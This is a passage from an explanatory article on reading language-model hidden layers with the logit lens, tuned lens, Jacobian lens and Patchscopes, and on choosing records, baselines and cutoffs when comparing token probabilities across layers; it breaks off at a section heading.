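# Measuring probability shifts against a baseline when reading a language model's hidden layers

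## How tokens are read out of a model's hidden layers

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time. To choose each piece, it passes the preceding text through a stack of layers and, after the last one, computes a probability for every possible next piece. Interpretability researchers have built tools that compute similar probabilities from the layers in between. They can use these tools to investigate, for example, at what depth a model processing the word "bank" in a sentence about a river starts to carry information about shores rather than money.

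A token's probability is hard to interpret on its own. A probability of 0.006 for " shore" may be a strong signal or no signal at all, depending on the value the tool returns when the text has nothing to do with rivers. Researchers therefore compare the probability with a baseline, the value they get when the information under study is absent. They can choose the baseline and make the comparison in several ways, and different choices can lead to opposite conclusions from the same readings.

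### From text to probabilities

A model first splits its input into tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. It often includes the space before a word, so " shore" and "shore" are different tokens. The full set of tokens is the model's vocabulary. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

Each input token becomes a vector, a list of numbers (1,600 of them in the largest GPT-2). The vector then passes through the layers, 48 in that model. Every layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. One part of the layer, attention, brings in information from earlier positions in the text; another, the multilayer perceptron, works on each position separately. Writing h_ℓ for the vector after layer ℓ and F_ℓ for the update that the layer computes:

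h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + F_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1))

The vector h_ℓ is a token's hidden state at layer ℓ. Papers also use the term "residual stream" for the sequence of hidden states at one position across layers. In the lowest layers, the hidden state encodes little more than the identity of the current token, and by the last layer it encodes a prediction of the next token.

To get that prediction out, the model rescales the final hidden state to a standard size (the final normalisation) and multiplies it by an output matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a raw score, its logit z. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

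p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit can't be interpreted by itself. Doubling every logit, to 4, 2 and 0, keeps the tokens in the same order but sharpens the distribution to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

Probabilities in a real vocabulary are mostly tiny (an even spread over GPT-2's vocabulary would give each token 0.00002), and for this reason researchers often work with the logarithm of the probability, the log-probability:

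log p(i) = z_i − log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The last term is the same for every token in a distribution, so it cancels when one token's log-probability is subtracted from another's. The difference between two tokens' logits therefore equals the difference between their log-probabilities. In the small example, the first two tokens have log-probabilities of −0.41 and −1.41, and their logits also differ by 1.

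### Replacing the later layers

In 2020 a researcher who writes as nostalgebraist tried the model's last step, normalisation and output matrix, on hidden states from the middle of GPT-2. The resulting distributions made sense. In *interpreting GPT* nostalgebraist named the method the logit lens:

logit lens at layer ℓ = softmax(W · norm(h_ℓ))

A readout is the distribution over tokens that a tool produces from one hidden state. The logit lens needs no training. It runs the model on a prompt, saves one token's hidden state at every layer, and applies the formula to each. The same multiplication works at every layer because, as *RomanLens* (2025) points out, hidden states have the same shape throughout the model. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) interprets the result as the prediction the model would make if it skipped all later layers. The formula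 includes normalisation because training fitted the output matrix to normalised vectors, as *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) makes explicit. Implementations vary in detail. The original post, for example, normalised the hidden state but left out the learned scaling that GPT-2 applies afterwards.

nostalgebraist's explanation for why the logit lens works is that each layer only adds to the vector, so a model can easily learn to leave most of it unchanged, and the layers tend to use the same coordinate system. This isn't guaranteed, because a model could rotate the vector at every layer and undo the rotation at the end. The model would lose no information, but the logit lens would return gibberish.

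Something of the sort does happen. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens gives no plausible predictions on several model families, among them BLOOM and GPT-Neo. They saw two causes. The logit lens in effect sets all later updates to zero, which is a poor stand-in if those updates are far from zero on average. The coordinates also drift from layer to layer. Their tuned lens therefore learns a correction for each layer, a matrix A_ℓ for the drift and a constant vector b_ℓ for the average update (together, an affine map):

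tuned lens at layer ℓ = softmax(W · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

Training adjusts only A_ℓ and b_ℓ and leaves the model unchanged. A_ℓ starts as the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. Training then minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the readout and the model's final distribution. This divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Belrose and colleagues trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, about 65 million tokens in all, and used no human labels.

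The final distribution is a reasonable target for studying how early a prediction forms, but a bad one for studying what the model computes on the way. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a prompt that requires the model to identify the planet Mars before it can answer "red". The tuned lens returned "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards and never ranked Mars first. They also found that in the first third of the network the matrix A_ℓ had almost no effect, and the constant b_ℓ accounted for nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens. Because b_ℓ does not depend on the prompt, an early-layer probability from a tuned lens may mostly reflect general expectations about text and contain little information about the specific prompt.

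Gurnee and colleagues proposed a different stand-in for the later layers. Suppose one nudges a single component of the hidden state at layer ℓ and lets the rest of the model run. The final hidden state shifts a little, at that position and at every later one. The Jacobian is the matrix of all these rates of change, one entry for each pair of an input component and an output component. A Jacobian from one prompt mixes what a hidden state generally leads to with what it happens to do in that context, so they average:

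J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t) over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

Jacobian lens at layer ℓ = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

To compute J_ℓ, they ran the model on 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens from text like the training data. For each prompt, they ran one backward pass per component of the final hidden state, and each pass gave one row of every layer's matrix. They averaged over positions and then over prompts. Their default for Sonnet 4.5 takes the derivative of the second-to-last layer, because the final block sometimes adds noise to the readouts. This produces one matrix per layer that works for any prompt, though *U-Space* (2026) notes that each model checkpoint needs its own matrices. In their tests, a Jacobian lens computed from as few as 10 prompts already beat the other two lenses, and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) used only 300 short WikiText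 passages.

The Jacobian lens becomes the logit lens if J_ℓ is replaced with the identity matrix, but its output has a different meaning. Because the Jacobian lens's average includes later positions, a high score for a token means that hidden states like this one tend to make the token more likely now or at some later point. The scores are therefore not a forecast of the next token, even though softmax gives them that form.

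The choice of lens can change what is read out of a hidden layer. Gurnee and colleagues compared lenses on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the question nor the answer. The Jacobian lens recovered the concept best on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was small on two. It was the worst at predicting the model's actual next token through most of the network, which they consider desirable. These are the developers' own tests, but smaller comparisons by others point the same way. A Hugging Face community article, *J-Space* (2026), tested a single prompt, "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", on the 34-layer model Gemma 3 4B. "Spiders" appeared in the Jacobian lens at layer 21 and was the top concept at layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026)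 compared the two lenses on 125 cases with the model Minerva-7B and found a different rank for the correct token in only 14. In four of those, the correct token ranked 8 or 9 under the Jacobian lens and between 17 and 21 under the logit lens, so the choice of lens determined whether it met the study's cutoff of rank 10.

### Patchscopes: moving the hidden state into another prompt

The three lenses replace the later layers with something simpler. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, kept the later layers and replaced the text around the hidden state. Their method takes a vector from one run of a model and inserts it into another:

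1. Run the model on the source prompt and save the hidden state of the chosen token at layer ℓ.
2. Transform the hidden state with a function f, or leave it as it is.
3. Run a model on a second text, the target prompt, up to layer ℓ*.
4. Overwrite the hidden state at one position of the target prompt with the saved one, let the remaining layers run, and read the output.

The experimenter chooses five things: the target prompt, the position in it, the function f, the model that processes the target prompt (which may differ from the model being read), and the layer ℓ*. The logit lens and the tuned lens are special cases in which ℓ* is the last layer, so no layers remain to run and the wording of the target prompt makes no difference.

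Ghandeharioun and colleagues read tokens with a token-identity prompt, which requires no training. The prompt has the form "tok1→tok1; tok2→tok2; …; tokk", where the tokens are random, and the saved hidden state replaces that of the last token. The repeated pairs set up a copying pattern, so the model's output should name whatever the inserted vector represents. The target layer ℓ* equals the source layer ℓ, so a hidden state from layer 15 goes in at layer 15, in the coordinates that the next layer expects.

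The Patchscopes paper tested how often the top token of the readout matched the model's real next token, on four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters. From layer 10 upwards, the Patchscope with a token-identity prompt beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens on every model, by up to 98% in layers 18 to 22. Below layer 10 all the methods did badly, and the Patchscope was no better than the logit lens. The paper's "tuned lens" was a linear regression from one layer's hidden states to the last layer's. Belrose and colleagues train theirs to match output distributions, so the comparison does not show how well the original tuned lens would have done.

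If a Patchscope readout produces " shore", this shows only that the model could get from the inserted vector to " shore". The vector need not have contained " shore" in any explicit form, because the remaining layers, though they can no longer access the source sentence, can draw on everything the model learned in training. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also warn that generating several tokens can contaminate the readout, since the later tokens can still attend to the original placeholder in the layers below the insertion. Reading only a single next token, at the position of the insertion, avoids that problem.

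The target prompt also contributes to the output probabilities, independently of the source sentence, because it gives every token in the vocabulary some probability before anyone inserts anything. A prompt full of arrows and semicolons makes arrows and semicolons likely, and common words start with higher probabilities than rare ones.

### Why raw scores from different layers do not compare

Several things besides the information in the hidden state can affect the probability of " shore" at layers 5, 15 and 25, so a rise across those layers does not necessarily mean that an idea is growing stronger.

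Hidden states at different layers use different coordinates. Belrose and colleagues compared covariance matrices, which record how the components of a hidden state vary together, and found that they were less alike the more layers lay between them, often with a sharp change at the final layer. A low logit-lens probability at an early layer may therefore mean that the information is missing, or that the output matrix does not fit that layer's coordinates. The Jacobian lens leaves a similar doubt, because its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the model, and Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether those layers lack the content or hold it in a form their lens cannot recover. Patchscopes with ℓ* equal to ℓ keep the coordinates right, but the number of layers between the hidden state and the readout varies. In a 32-layer model, a hidden state from layer 5 goes through 27 more layers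 and one from layer 25 goes through 7, so the measurement itself changes with depth.

Readouts also differ in sharpness. The three-token example showed that doubling the logits changes every probability without changing the order, and real readouts vary in this way from layer to layer. Gurnee and colleagues measured sharpness by excess kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few logits stand far above the rest. It was near zero through the first third of Sonnet 4.5, then rose, and fell again in the last few layers. A token can therefore keep the same rank but gain probability just because the whole readout has become more peaked. Comparing logits instead of probabilities doesn't solve this problem. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes out the Jacobian lens term by term, and the normalisation there divides every score by the size of the transformed vector. All tokens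 in one readout share that divisor, so it doesn't affect their order, but it differs between layers and prompts.

A tool can also favour certain tokens whatever the prompt, as Belrose and colleagues showed for the logit lens, and how strongly it does so varies with depth.

In the last layers, the hidden state shifts towards predicting the next token. Gurnee and colleagues instructed Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the fragment "ook" in "crookedly", the Jacobian lens ranked "orange" first across a range of layers. In the final layers the top token became "edly", the rest of the word. The fall of "orange" there is weak evidence that the model has stopped representing oranges, because the next token dominates the readout in those layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used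 Patchscopes to extract facts about a word, such as the currency of a country. Where the method did worse than a trained classifier, it was almost always in the later layers, which they also attribute to the shift towards next-token prediction.

None of these tools measures what an individual layer contributes. *IG-Lens* (2026) makes this point about the logit lens, noting that it gives a probability at each depth, that these probabilities rise and fall, and that their sum over layers has no meaning.

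*U-Space* avoids comparing layers by fixing its readout layer in advance, at two-thirds of the depth, for every model and experiment. This is simple, but it can't show where in the model something happens. Finding that out requires comparing readings from different layers against a common reference.

### An invented example

The numbers that follow are invented. They come from no model and serve only to make the arithmetic concrete.

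A researcher wants to know whether a model has interpreted "bank" as a riverbank in a sentence about a river. She saves the hidden state of "bank" at layers 5, 15 and 25 and inserts each one into a token-identity prompt at the layer it came from. Each time, she records the probabilities of two candidate tokens she chose in advance, " shore" for the river meaning and " finance" for the money meaning. She also runs the same prompt with nothing inserted to get the baseline distribution, p0.

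| Readout | " shore" | " finance" |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline p0 (target prompt, nothing inserted) | 0.0002 | 0.010 |
| Layer 5 | 0.0004 | 0.012 |
| Layer 15 | 0.006 | 0.020 |
| Layer 25 | 0.030 | 0.015 |

At layer 15 the most probable token in the whole vocabulary is a comma, at 0.20.

At layer 15, the readout depends on the measure used. The top token is a punctuation mark, which is unrelated to either kind of bank. The raw probability of " finance" is more than three times that of " shore". However, the probability of " shore" is thirty times its baseline, while that of " finance" is only double. Subtracting the baseline puts " finance" ahead again, with a gain of 0.010 compared with 0.0058 for " shore".

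The researcher has several choices to make before she can say what the model has done with the word. From each readout, she can record the top token, a list of the most probable ones, a candidate's rank, or its probability. Since " shore" is not the only word for the edge of a river, she may want to add up the probabilities of " shore", " river" and their variants, perhaps over several positions in the text. She must also choose a baseline. The unpatched target prompt is one option, but another prompt, or another word in place of "bank", would give other values for p0. She can then compare each probability with p0 by subtracting, dividing or using a logarithmic scale. Finally, she needs checks to tell a real shift from one that a different sentence, a different target prompt or chance would also have produced.

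## Top token, top-k list, rank or probability: choosing what to record

A readout from GPT-2 has 50,257 probabilities for one position at one layer. The researcher in the "bank" example can't look at all of them, so she has to decide which few numbers to keep. Papers that use the logit lens usually show a grid with one cell for every layer and position. According to *PatchLens* (2026), each cell conventionally holds the most probable token and one number, which can be a probability, a rank, or the entropy, which is high when the probability is spread evenly over many tokens. The grid gives a quick overview, but it doesn't show which token came second.

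### What each record keeps and discards

For a candidate token t in a readout p, the usual records are:

- top-1: the token with the highest probability, whether or not it is t
- rank(t) = 1 + the number of tokens whose probability exceeds p(t)
- top-k membership: yes if rank(t) ≤ k, otherwise no
- nucleus membership: add up tokens from the most probable downwards until the sum reaches a chosen share, such as 0.9; yes if t is among them
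- probability: p(t), or its negative logarithm, −log p(t), which papers call the cross-entropy

Top-1 records only which token is most probable, so the record is the same whether a top-ranked comma has probability 0.20 or 0.99. Top-k membership can be checked for any token, but it doesn't show how far the token is from the cutoff. With k = 10, tokens at ranks 11 and 40,000 both count as absent.

Rank records the order of tokens but not the gaps in probability between them. Far down the list, where thousands of tokens have almost the same probability, a trivial change can move a token by thousands of places. A few very large ranks can also distort a mean, so the median is usually a safer summary. For example, ranks of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 10,000 have a mean of about 2,001 and a median of 1.

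Recording a token's probability preserves the size of the effect but doesn't show how the token compares with the others. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM Microscope* that a probability of 0.01 may be the highest in the readout after "The", when almost anything could follow. After "Harriet Tub", a token with the same probability would be far behind the top token.

Rank has a clear advantage over probability because it does not change when a readout only becomes sharper or flatter. Nucleus membership can change. In the three-token vocabulary with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, it takes two tokens to reach a total of 0.8. After the logits double, the first token has a probability of 0.87 and reaches that total alone, so the second token drops out of the nucleus even though it still ranks second.

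Rank and probability constrain each other only loosely. If t has rank r, then r tokens (t included) each have a probability of at least p(t), and together they can't exceed 1. Therefore:

rank(t) ≤ 1 / p(t)

At layer 15 of the "bank" example, " shore" has a probability of 0.006. The comma (0.20) and " finance" (0.020) are ahead of it, so its rank is at least 3. Those two tokens leave 0.78 for the rest of the vocabulary, which is enough for at most 130 tokens with a probability of 0.006 or more, including " shore". These probabilities therefore only show that its rank is between 3 and 132.

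Suppose the researcher also writes down the ranks (invented, like the probabilities):

| Readout | " shore": probability | rank | in top 10? | " finance": probability | rank | in top 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline p0 | 0.0002 | 900 | no | 0.010 | 14 | no |
| Layer 5 | 0.0004 | 610 | no | 0.012 | 12 | no |
| Layer 15 | 0.006 | 24 | no | 0.020 | 8 | yes |
| Layer 25 | 0.030 | 6 | yes | 0.015 | 11 | no |

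If she records only the top token at layer 15, she gets a comma and misses the thirtyfold rise of " shore". A top-10 list is arguably worse, because it gives a clear but misleading picture of the money meaning being present at layer 15 and giving way to the river meaning by layer 25. At layer 15, " finance" had moved up just six places from its baseline rank to enter the list, while " shore" had already climbed from 900th to 24th.

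Liu and colleagues provide some evidence on which of these records is most informative. They asked six models trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. At every layer they computed the entropy of the readout, along with the rank, nucleus membership and cross-entropy of the token the model went on to produce. They trained a random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees, to predict from these numbers whether the answer was correct. With logit-lens features, its accuracy ranged from 72.9% to 78.2% across the models, whereas always guessing the more common outcome would have given 56.5% to 73.5%. Entropy and cross-entropy at the final layer mattered most. Nucleus membership contributed so little that they left it out of their plots.

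This is only weak evidence against the yes/no records. The importance scores Liu and colleagues used tend to favour features with many possible values. Rank is also at a disadvantage at the final layer, because if a model always produces its most probable token, that token's rank there is always 1. Predicting whether an answer is correct is also a different task from finding out whether a hidden state carries a certain meaning.

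### What happens below the top token

In early layers, the top token depends heavily on the lens. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compares how often the top token was the correct next token under the logit lens and the tuned lens, using 204,800 tokens and a 12-layer model. After the first layer, the top token was correct 3.0% of the time under the logit lens and 9.0% under the tuned lens. After the seventh, it was correct 10.8% and 19.0% of the time. The lenses converged only at the last layer, where both reached 39.0%.

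The same table lists the share of tokens that first reached the top at each depth under the tuned lens. These shares add up to 46.9%, but only 39.0% of the correct tokens are on top at the end. About 8% of the correct tokens therefore reached the top at an earlier depth but did not stay there. Studies that record the first layer at which a token becomes top-1 include these cases. Recording the layer from which the token stays on top through the end would exclude them.

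The top token can also stop changing while the rest of the readout is still changing. In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2, on 60,000 tokens of news text. For each token position, they found the layer from which each of the top five places kept the same token through the final layer. On average, the places settled in order, from first to fifth. In one example, " toy" took first place for good at layer 44, " ball" took second at layer 45 and " ribbon" took third at layer 46, so a record of only the top token would show no change after layer 44.

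It is less clear how much this order means. Lioubashevski and colleagues propose that the model handles each place as a separate task and moves to the next when it finishes. But they found a similar order, up to the fourth place, in a GPT2-XL with random weights. Some of the effect may be simple arithmetic. The gaps between logits tend to shrink further down a ranking, and a token in second place can be displaced from above or below, so the same small updates will disturb lower places for longer.

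Their other result is more useful for deciding what to record. They checked how often the second-ranked token was the correct next word when the top token was wrong. It was correct in 31.99% of cases when it had settled at least seven layers before the end, and in 17.14% when it was determined only in the last layer. A list of the final top two tokens would not distinguish these cases, so recording only the final rank loses information about how long a token has held it.

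The most direct case for recording more than the top token comes from a model trained to produce filler in place of its intermediate steps. Bharadwaj (2024), in *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a small model (4 layers, 34 million parameters) from scratch on a puzzle. Each input consists of seven triples of digits, and the model must say whether there are three triples whose digits add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. In half of the 10 million training examples, the intermediate steps were written out before the answer, and in the other half, rows of dots replaced them. The model could then be run in the second format, where its visible output before the answer is only filler.

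Bharadwaj applied the logit lens at the positions of the filler dots. In layers 1 and 2, the top tokens were mostly numbers from the puzzle and its intermediate steps. The dot began to appear as the top token in layer 3 and dominated layer 4, the final layer, where the numbers often ranked second. A top-1 record of the final layer would therefore consist almost entirely of dots.

Bharadwaj also tried to recover the steps by changing how the model picks its output. Whenever the filler token ranked first, the procedure chose the second-ranked token instead and fed it back into the model. The resulting sequences led to the right answer more often than sequences with random tokens in place of the filler, and Bharadwaj concludes that the hidden steps can be recovered without loss of performance.

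The ranks support a weaker conclusion. The procedure feeds each number back in, so the model soon has written-out steps to work from, as it did in half of its training examples. From then on, it may be solving the puzzle in its visible text. Random tokens are also an easy baseline to beat. A harder test would leave the dots in place and compare the rank of the correct intermediate number with the rank of a number from a different puzzle. Bharadwaj acknowledges that the task is artificial and the model small. Still, the study clearly shows that the second-ranked token can carry content that the top token does not.

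### Common words, rare words and unstable lists

Top tokens in early layers can be unreliable, and Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that the pattern of errors depends on the lens. They cut Wikipedia passages off at random points, gave them to four open models (GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B) and recorded the top token at each layer. They sorted these tokens by how often they occur in English Wikipedia. The ten most frequent tokens, which include punctuation marks and words like "the", make up about a quarter of that text.

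Under the tuned lens, these ten tokens made up more than 75% of the top tokens at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, but only 33% at the final layer. About 80% of the early top tokens differed from the model's eventual prediction, and the share was close to 100% for those outside the thousand most frequent tokens. Gupta and colleagues interpret the early top tokens as statistical guesses that later layers refine as information about the context comes in.

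Under the logit lens, the pattern reversed: rare tokens from outside the thousand most frequent dominated the top predictions in early layers, and the ten most frequent tokens were a minority. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens failing to decode early hidden states. A readout close to noise will mostly rank rare tokens first because the vocabulary contains tens of thousands of them.

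The common words may instead come from the tuned lens itself, and Gupta and colleagues tested for this. First, they averaged each token's probability over many passages. In early layers, the tuned lens gave frequent tokens about the same average probability as the model's final output does, while the logit lens gave them far less. They concluded that the tuned lens doesn't inflate common words. However, a lens that ignored the hidden state and always returned the model's average output would pass this check perfectly, and it would put a common word on top every time. The tuned lens could plausibly behave this way in early layers, where it can rely heavily on its constant vector b_ℓ.

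Their second check was to train a new tuned lens in which the token "the" counted for a thousandth of its usual weight. "The" was still the second most frequent top token in the early layers of Pythia-6.9B. This is better evidence, though it covers only one token. They also argue, less convincingly, that a bias from training would show up at every layer, because they train the lens for each layer with the same objective. *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (2022) explains that when nothing is known about the context, the best prediction is each word's overall frequency. A lens trained to predict the output from an uninformative hidden state would learn to make that prediction, so the bias would appear only in the early layers, where the hidden state is uninformative.

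The experiments don't settle whether early hidden states encode a guess at a common word or encode little about the next token, with the lens supplying the word frequencies. Either way, for someone tracking " shore", a common word at the top of an early tuned-lens readout is not evidence against the river meaning.

Readouts can also vary between neighbouring layers. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied Huginn-3.5B, a model that sends its hidden states through the same four blocks repeatedly. With 16 rounds, plus two blocks at each end, a token passes through 68 blocks. They gave the model 100 short arithmetic questions, such as (9 + 8) * 2, and followed the rank of its final predicted token.

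In most models, such a rank improves fairly smoothly with depth, but in Huginn it swung up and down by large factors in a cycle of four blocks. Under the logit lens, the token ranked well after the first three blocks of each round and very badly after the fourth. Lu and colleagues then used a second lens, which sends the hidden state through the model's two closing blocks (the "coda") before the output matrix. Under this coda lens, the token ranked well after the fourth block and badly after the others. For one hidden state from the fourth block, the five most probable tokens were "inc", "unity", "friendships", "igne" and "impulse" under the logit lens, but "6", "5", "1", "7" and "2" under the coda lens. Someone who saw only the first list would have concluded that the state contained no arithmetic.

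Lu and colleagues then asked whether the model works out intermediate results before the final one. If so, the token "6" should rise before "7" for 2*3+1. They selected 67 questions that the model answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits, and read each lens only at the block where it best matched the final prediction. Both digits rose quickly in the first rounds, with the final answer ahead, so they found little evidence of step-by-step work. They plotted the rank of "the" as a reference, but a digit that appears nowhere in the calculation would have been better. An arithmetic question makes all digits likely, and if the ten digits fill the first ten places, an intermediate result will rank in the top ten whether or not the model has computed it.

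### How word frequency distorts rank

Rank is immune to changes in sharpness, but a constant added to some tokens' logits will change it. GPT-2 adds such a constant. After rescaling the hidden state (to h̄), its final normalisation multiplies each component by a learned factor γ and adds a learned vector β. The output matrix W then gives:

logits = W(γ ⊙ h̄ + β) = W(γ ⊙ h̄) + Wβ

where ⊙ stands for multiplying component by component. The last term, Wβ, contains one number per token and does not depend on the prompt, the position or the layer. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) reports experiments on BERT and GPT-2 in which this bias raised the probability of frequent words and lowered that of rare ones. Any lens that uses GPT-2's complete final normalisation adds the same head start for common words to every readout. Llama models have no β, but Gupta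 and colleagues found common words on top of their early tuned-lens readouts too, so frequency can get in by other routes.

A 2026 replication of the Jacobian lens on GPT-2, posted on an online forum by a self-described beginner, suggests how much the constant term can affect ranks. The replicator ran the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on 60 prompts and recorded the median rank of the token that the model predicted. The constant term correlated with the logarithm of token frequency at r = 0.656 over a sample of 300,000 tokens. Subtracting it worsened the median rank at layer 0 from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the Jacobian lens. The latter is worse than a random ordering of the 50,257-token vocabulary would achieve. Most of the apparent success at layer 0 therefore came from token frequency.

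Ranking tokens by frequency works well because most of the tokens to be predicted are common. Based on Gupta and colleagues' figures for Wikipedia, the 100 most frequent tokens cover 39% to 45% of the text and the 1,000 most frequent cover 60% to 65%. A lens that ignored its input and always ranked the vocabulary by frequency would therefore give the next token a median rank between 101 and 1,000. By comparison, a median rank of 910 out of 50,257 is unimpressive, even though it puts the token in the top 2% of the vocabulary.

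The forum replication is an even clearer warning about median rank, which rewarded a lens for predicting punctuation. In GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. Setting all but the largest 1% of the entries in the Jacobian matrices to zero made it do better than the logit lens at 7 of the 11. But across all 60 prompts, the trimmed lens ranked only nine different tokens first, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. The remaining entries traced back to a few components of GPT-2's hidden states that are known for their extreme values.

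The replication is too limited to settle which lens is better. It covers only GPT-2 small and medium (up to 355 million parameters), old models on which the logit lens works unusually well. The author computed the Jacobian matrices from 30 and later 150 text sequences, compared with the 1,000 prompts Gurnee and colleagues used, and relied on AI for the code. The replication also tests how well the lenses recover the model's next token, a task at which Gurnee and colleagues expect their lens to do badly. The warning about rank still holds because it follows from the arithmetic of the constant term and from the list of nine tokens, which anyone can check.

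Subtracting the constant term removes only the part of the frequency effect that is in β. Recalibrating a Patchscope's logits is a related correction that requires choosing a baseline. A simpler safeguard is to track a control token about as frequent as the candidate. If " shore" rises from 900th place to 24th while an equally common but unrelated word such as " violin" stays near 900th, frequency can't explain the difference. Counting how many different tokens ever reach the top across all prompts also helps, and would have immediately revealed the replicator's nine filler tokens.

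### Fixing k before looking

Whether a token is in the top k depends on k, so a researcher who chooses k after seeing the ranks can get either answer. " shore" ranks 24th at layer 15, so the river meaning counts as present with k = 25 but absent with k = 20. The researcher should therefore choose k beforehand, based on how often an unrelated word would make the list.

A rough estimate assumes that every token is equally likely to appear. A particular token then enters a list of k with probability k/V, where V is the size of the vocabulary. For k = 10 and GPT-2's vocabulary, that is 0.0002. The figure looks reassuringly small, but people who scan a list rarely look for a single token. Suppose the researcher would accept any of 200 tokens as a sign of the river meaning, including " water", " boat", " mud" and their variants. The chance that at least one of them appears in a list of length k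 is about:

1 − (1 − 200/V)^k

This comes to 4% for k = 10, 8% for k = 20 and 33% for k = 100. With a list of 100 tokens, about one in three random readouts would seem to show a riverbank.

The true rate can be higher or lower, because real readouts rank common words higher and related words tend to rise together. The researcher can measure it by running the same readout on, say, 200 sentences unrelated to rivers and counting how often " shore" ranks within the first k. If it does so in 2 sentences for k = 50 and in 30 for k = 500, the chance rates are 1% and 15%, and k = 50 is the more sensible cutoff. The sentences should resemble the original in length and style, and the count must come from the same layer, since common words appear near the top more often at some layers than at others. Searching several layers or tokens further raises the chance of a false hit.

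A small k can exclude relevant tokens, because words for the same idea, such as " shore", " river" and " coast", compete with one another (surface form competition) and can keep each other out of a short list. Gupta and colleagues ran into a related problem when looking for the layer at which a model had gathered the possible answers to a multiple-choice question. They defined that layer as the first where the top four tokens were exactly the options A, B, C and D. For a task with the answers "positive" and "negative", the top two tokens had to be those two words.

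To check this measure without a lens, they moved hidden states from the second task into the first. When they did this at early layers, the model still answered with a letter, and at later layers it answered "positive" or "negative". The layer where the answer changed matched the top-k measure in GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B, but not in Llama3-8B. In Llama3-8B, " neutral", which was not an option, was among the top two tokens through many of the middle layers, and sometimes a lower-case letter displaced an option. One extra token was enough to make the measure place the change at too late a layer. Recording the rank of each option would have avoided this, as would reporting results for several values of k.

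### Lists for discovery, fixed candidates for testing

Unlike a fixed set of candidate tokens, a top-k list can include tokens nobody thought of. Lu and colleagues found the digits in Huginn's fourth block because they looked at the five most probable tokens under both lenses. A researcher who tracked only " shore" and " finance" would never notice that the model had interpreted "bank" as a row of switches. A list is the right record at the start of a project, when it isn't clear what to look for.

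Candidates chosen in advance are better for testing a claim. Bharadwaj knew from the puzzle which numbers the written-out steps would contain, and Lu and colleagues knew from the arithmetic that the intermediate result of 2*3+1 is 6. Their claims could have turned out to be wrong, because the tokens they were looking for could have ranked low.

Using the same list to choose a token and to test it is circular. Suppose the researcher scans the readout at layer 15 for tokens far above their baseline, notices " shore", and then reports that it is thirty times above its baseline at that layer. She chose the token because it was far above its baseline, so the number can't count as a test. This is true even when the rise is large. If chance alone lifted only one token in 10,000 by a factor of thirty, a vocabulary of 50,257 would still contain about five such tokens in every readout. A word like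 "bank" is connected to rivers, money, blood, data and switches, so there is a fair chance that one of the five will seem meaningful.

To avoid this, she can compile the list from half of her river sentences, pick candidates from it, and record them with the layer and cutoff before measuring them on the other half. If " shore" made the list by chance or because of one sentence's wording, it will usually fall back towards its baseline in the second half. Choosing a layer or a lens by how good its tokens look requires the same precaution.

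She can still keep the other records, since all of them can be computed from the full set of logits. A probability can't be recovered from a rank, nor a rank from a top-1 token. If storage is limited, she can save just three numbers for each candidate at each layer (its logit, its rank and the term log Σ_j exp(z_j), which converts the logit to a log-probability), along with the twenty or so most probable tokens. The same applies to the baseline readouts, because a rank of 24 at layer 15 is hard to interpret without knowing that the baseline rank was 900.

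## Adding up alternative tokens and positions

A candidate token stands for one spelling of one word. A model that has interpreted "bank" as a riverbank may put probability on " shore", but also on "shore" without the space, " Shore", " shores", " coast" or the French " rive". Because the probabilities of all tokens sum to 1, a rise in one of these can lower the others. A researcher who tracks only " shore" can therefore conclude that the model's interpretation has changed when only the wording has.

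Some of the variety comes from the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Lee and Yoshinaga (2026), in *Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories*, list six tokens for the word "True", covering title case, upper case and lower case, each with and without a leading space. Inflections and synonyms add more alternatives, as do translations in a multilingual model. If the vocabulary lacks a word, only the word's first piece shows up, so a model about to write " estuary" might put its probability on " est".

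### Surface form competition

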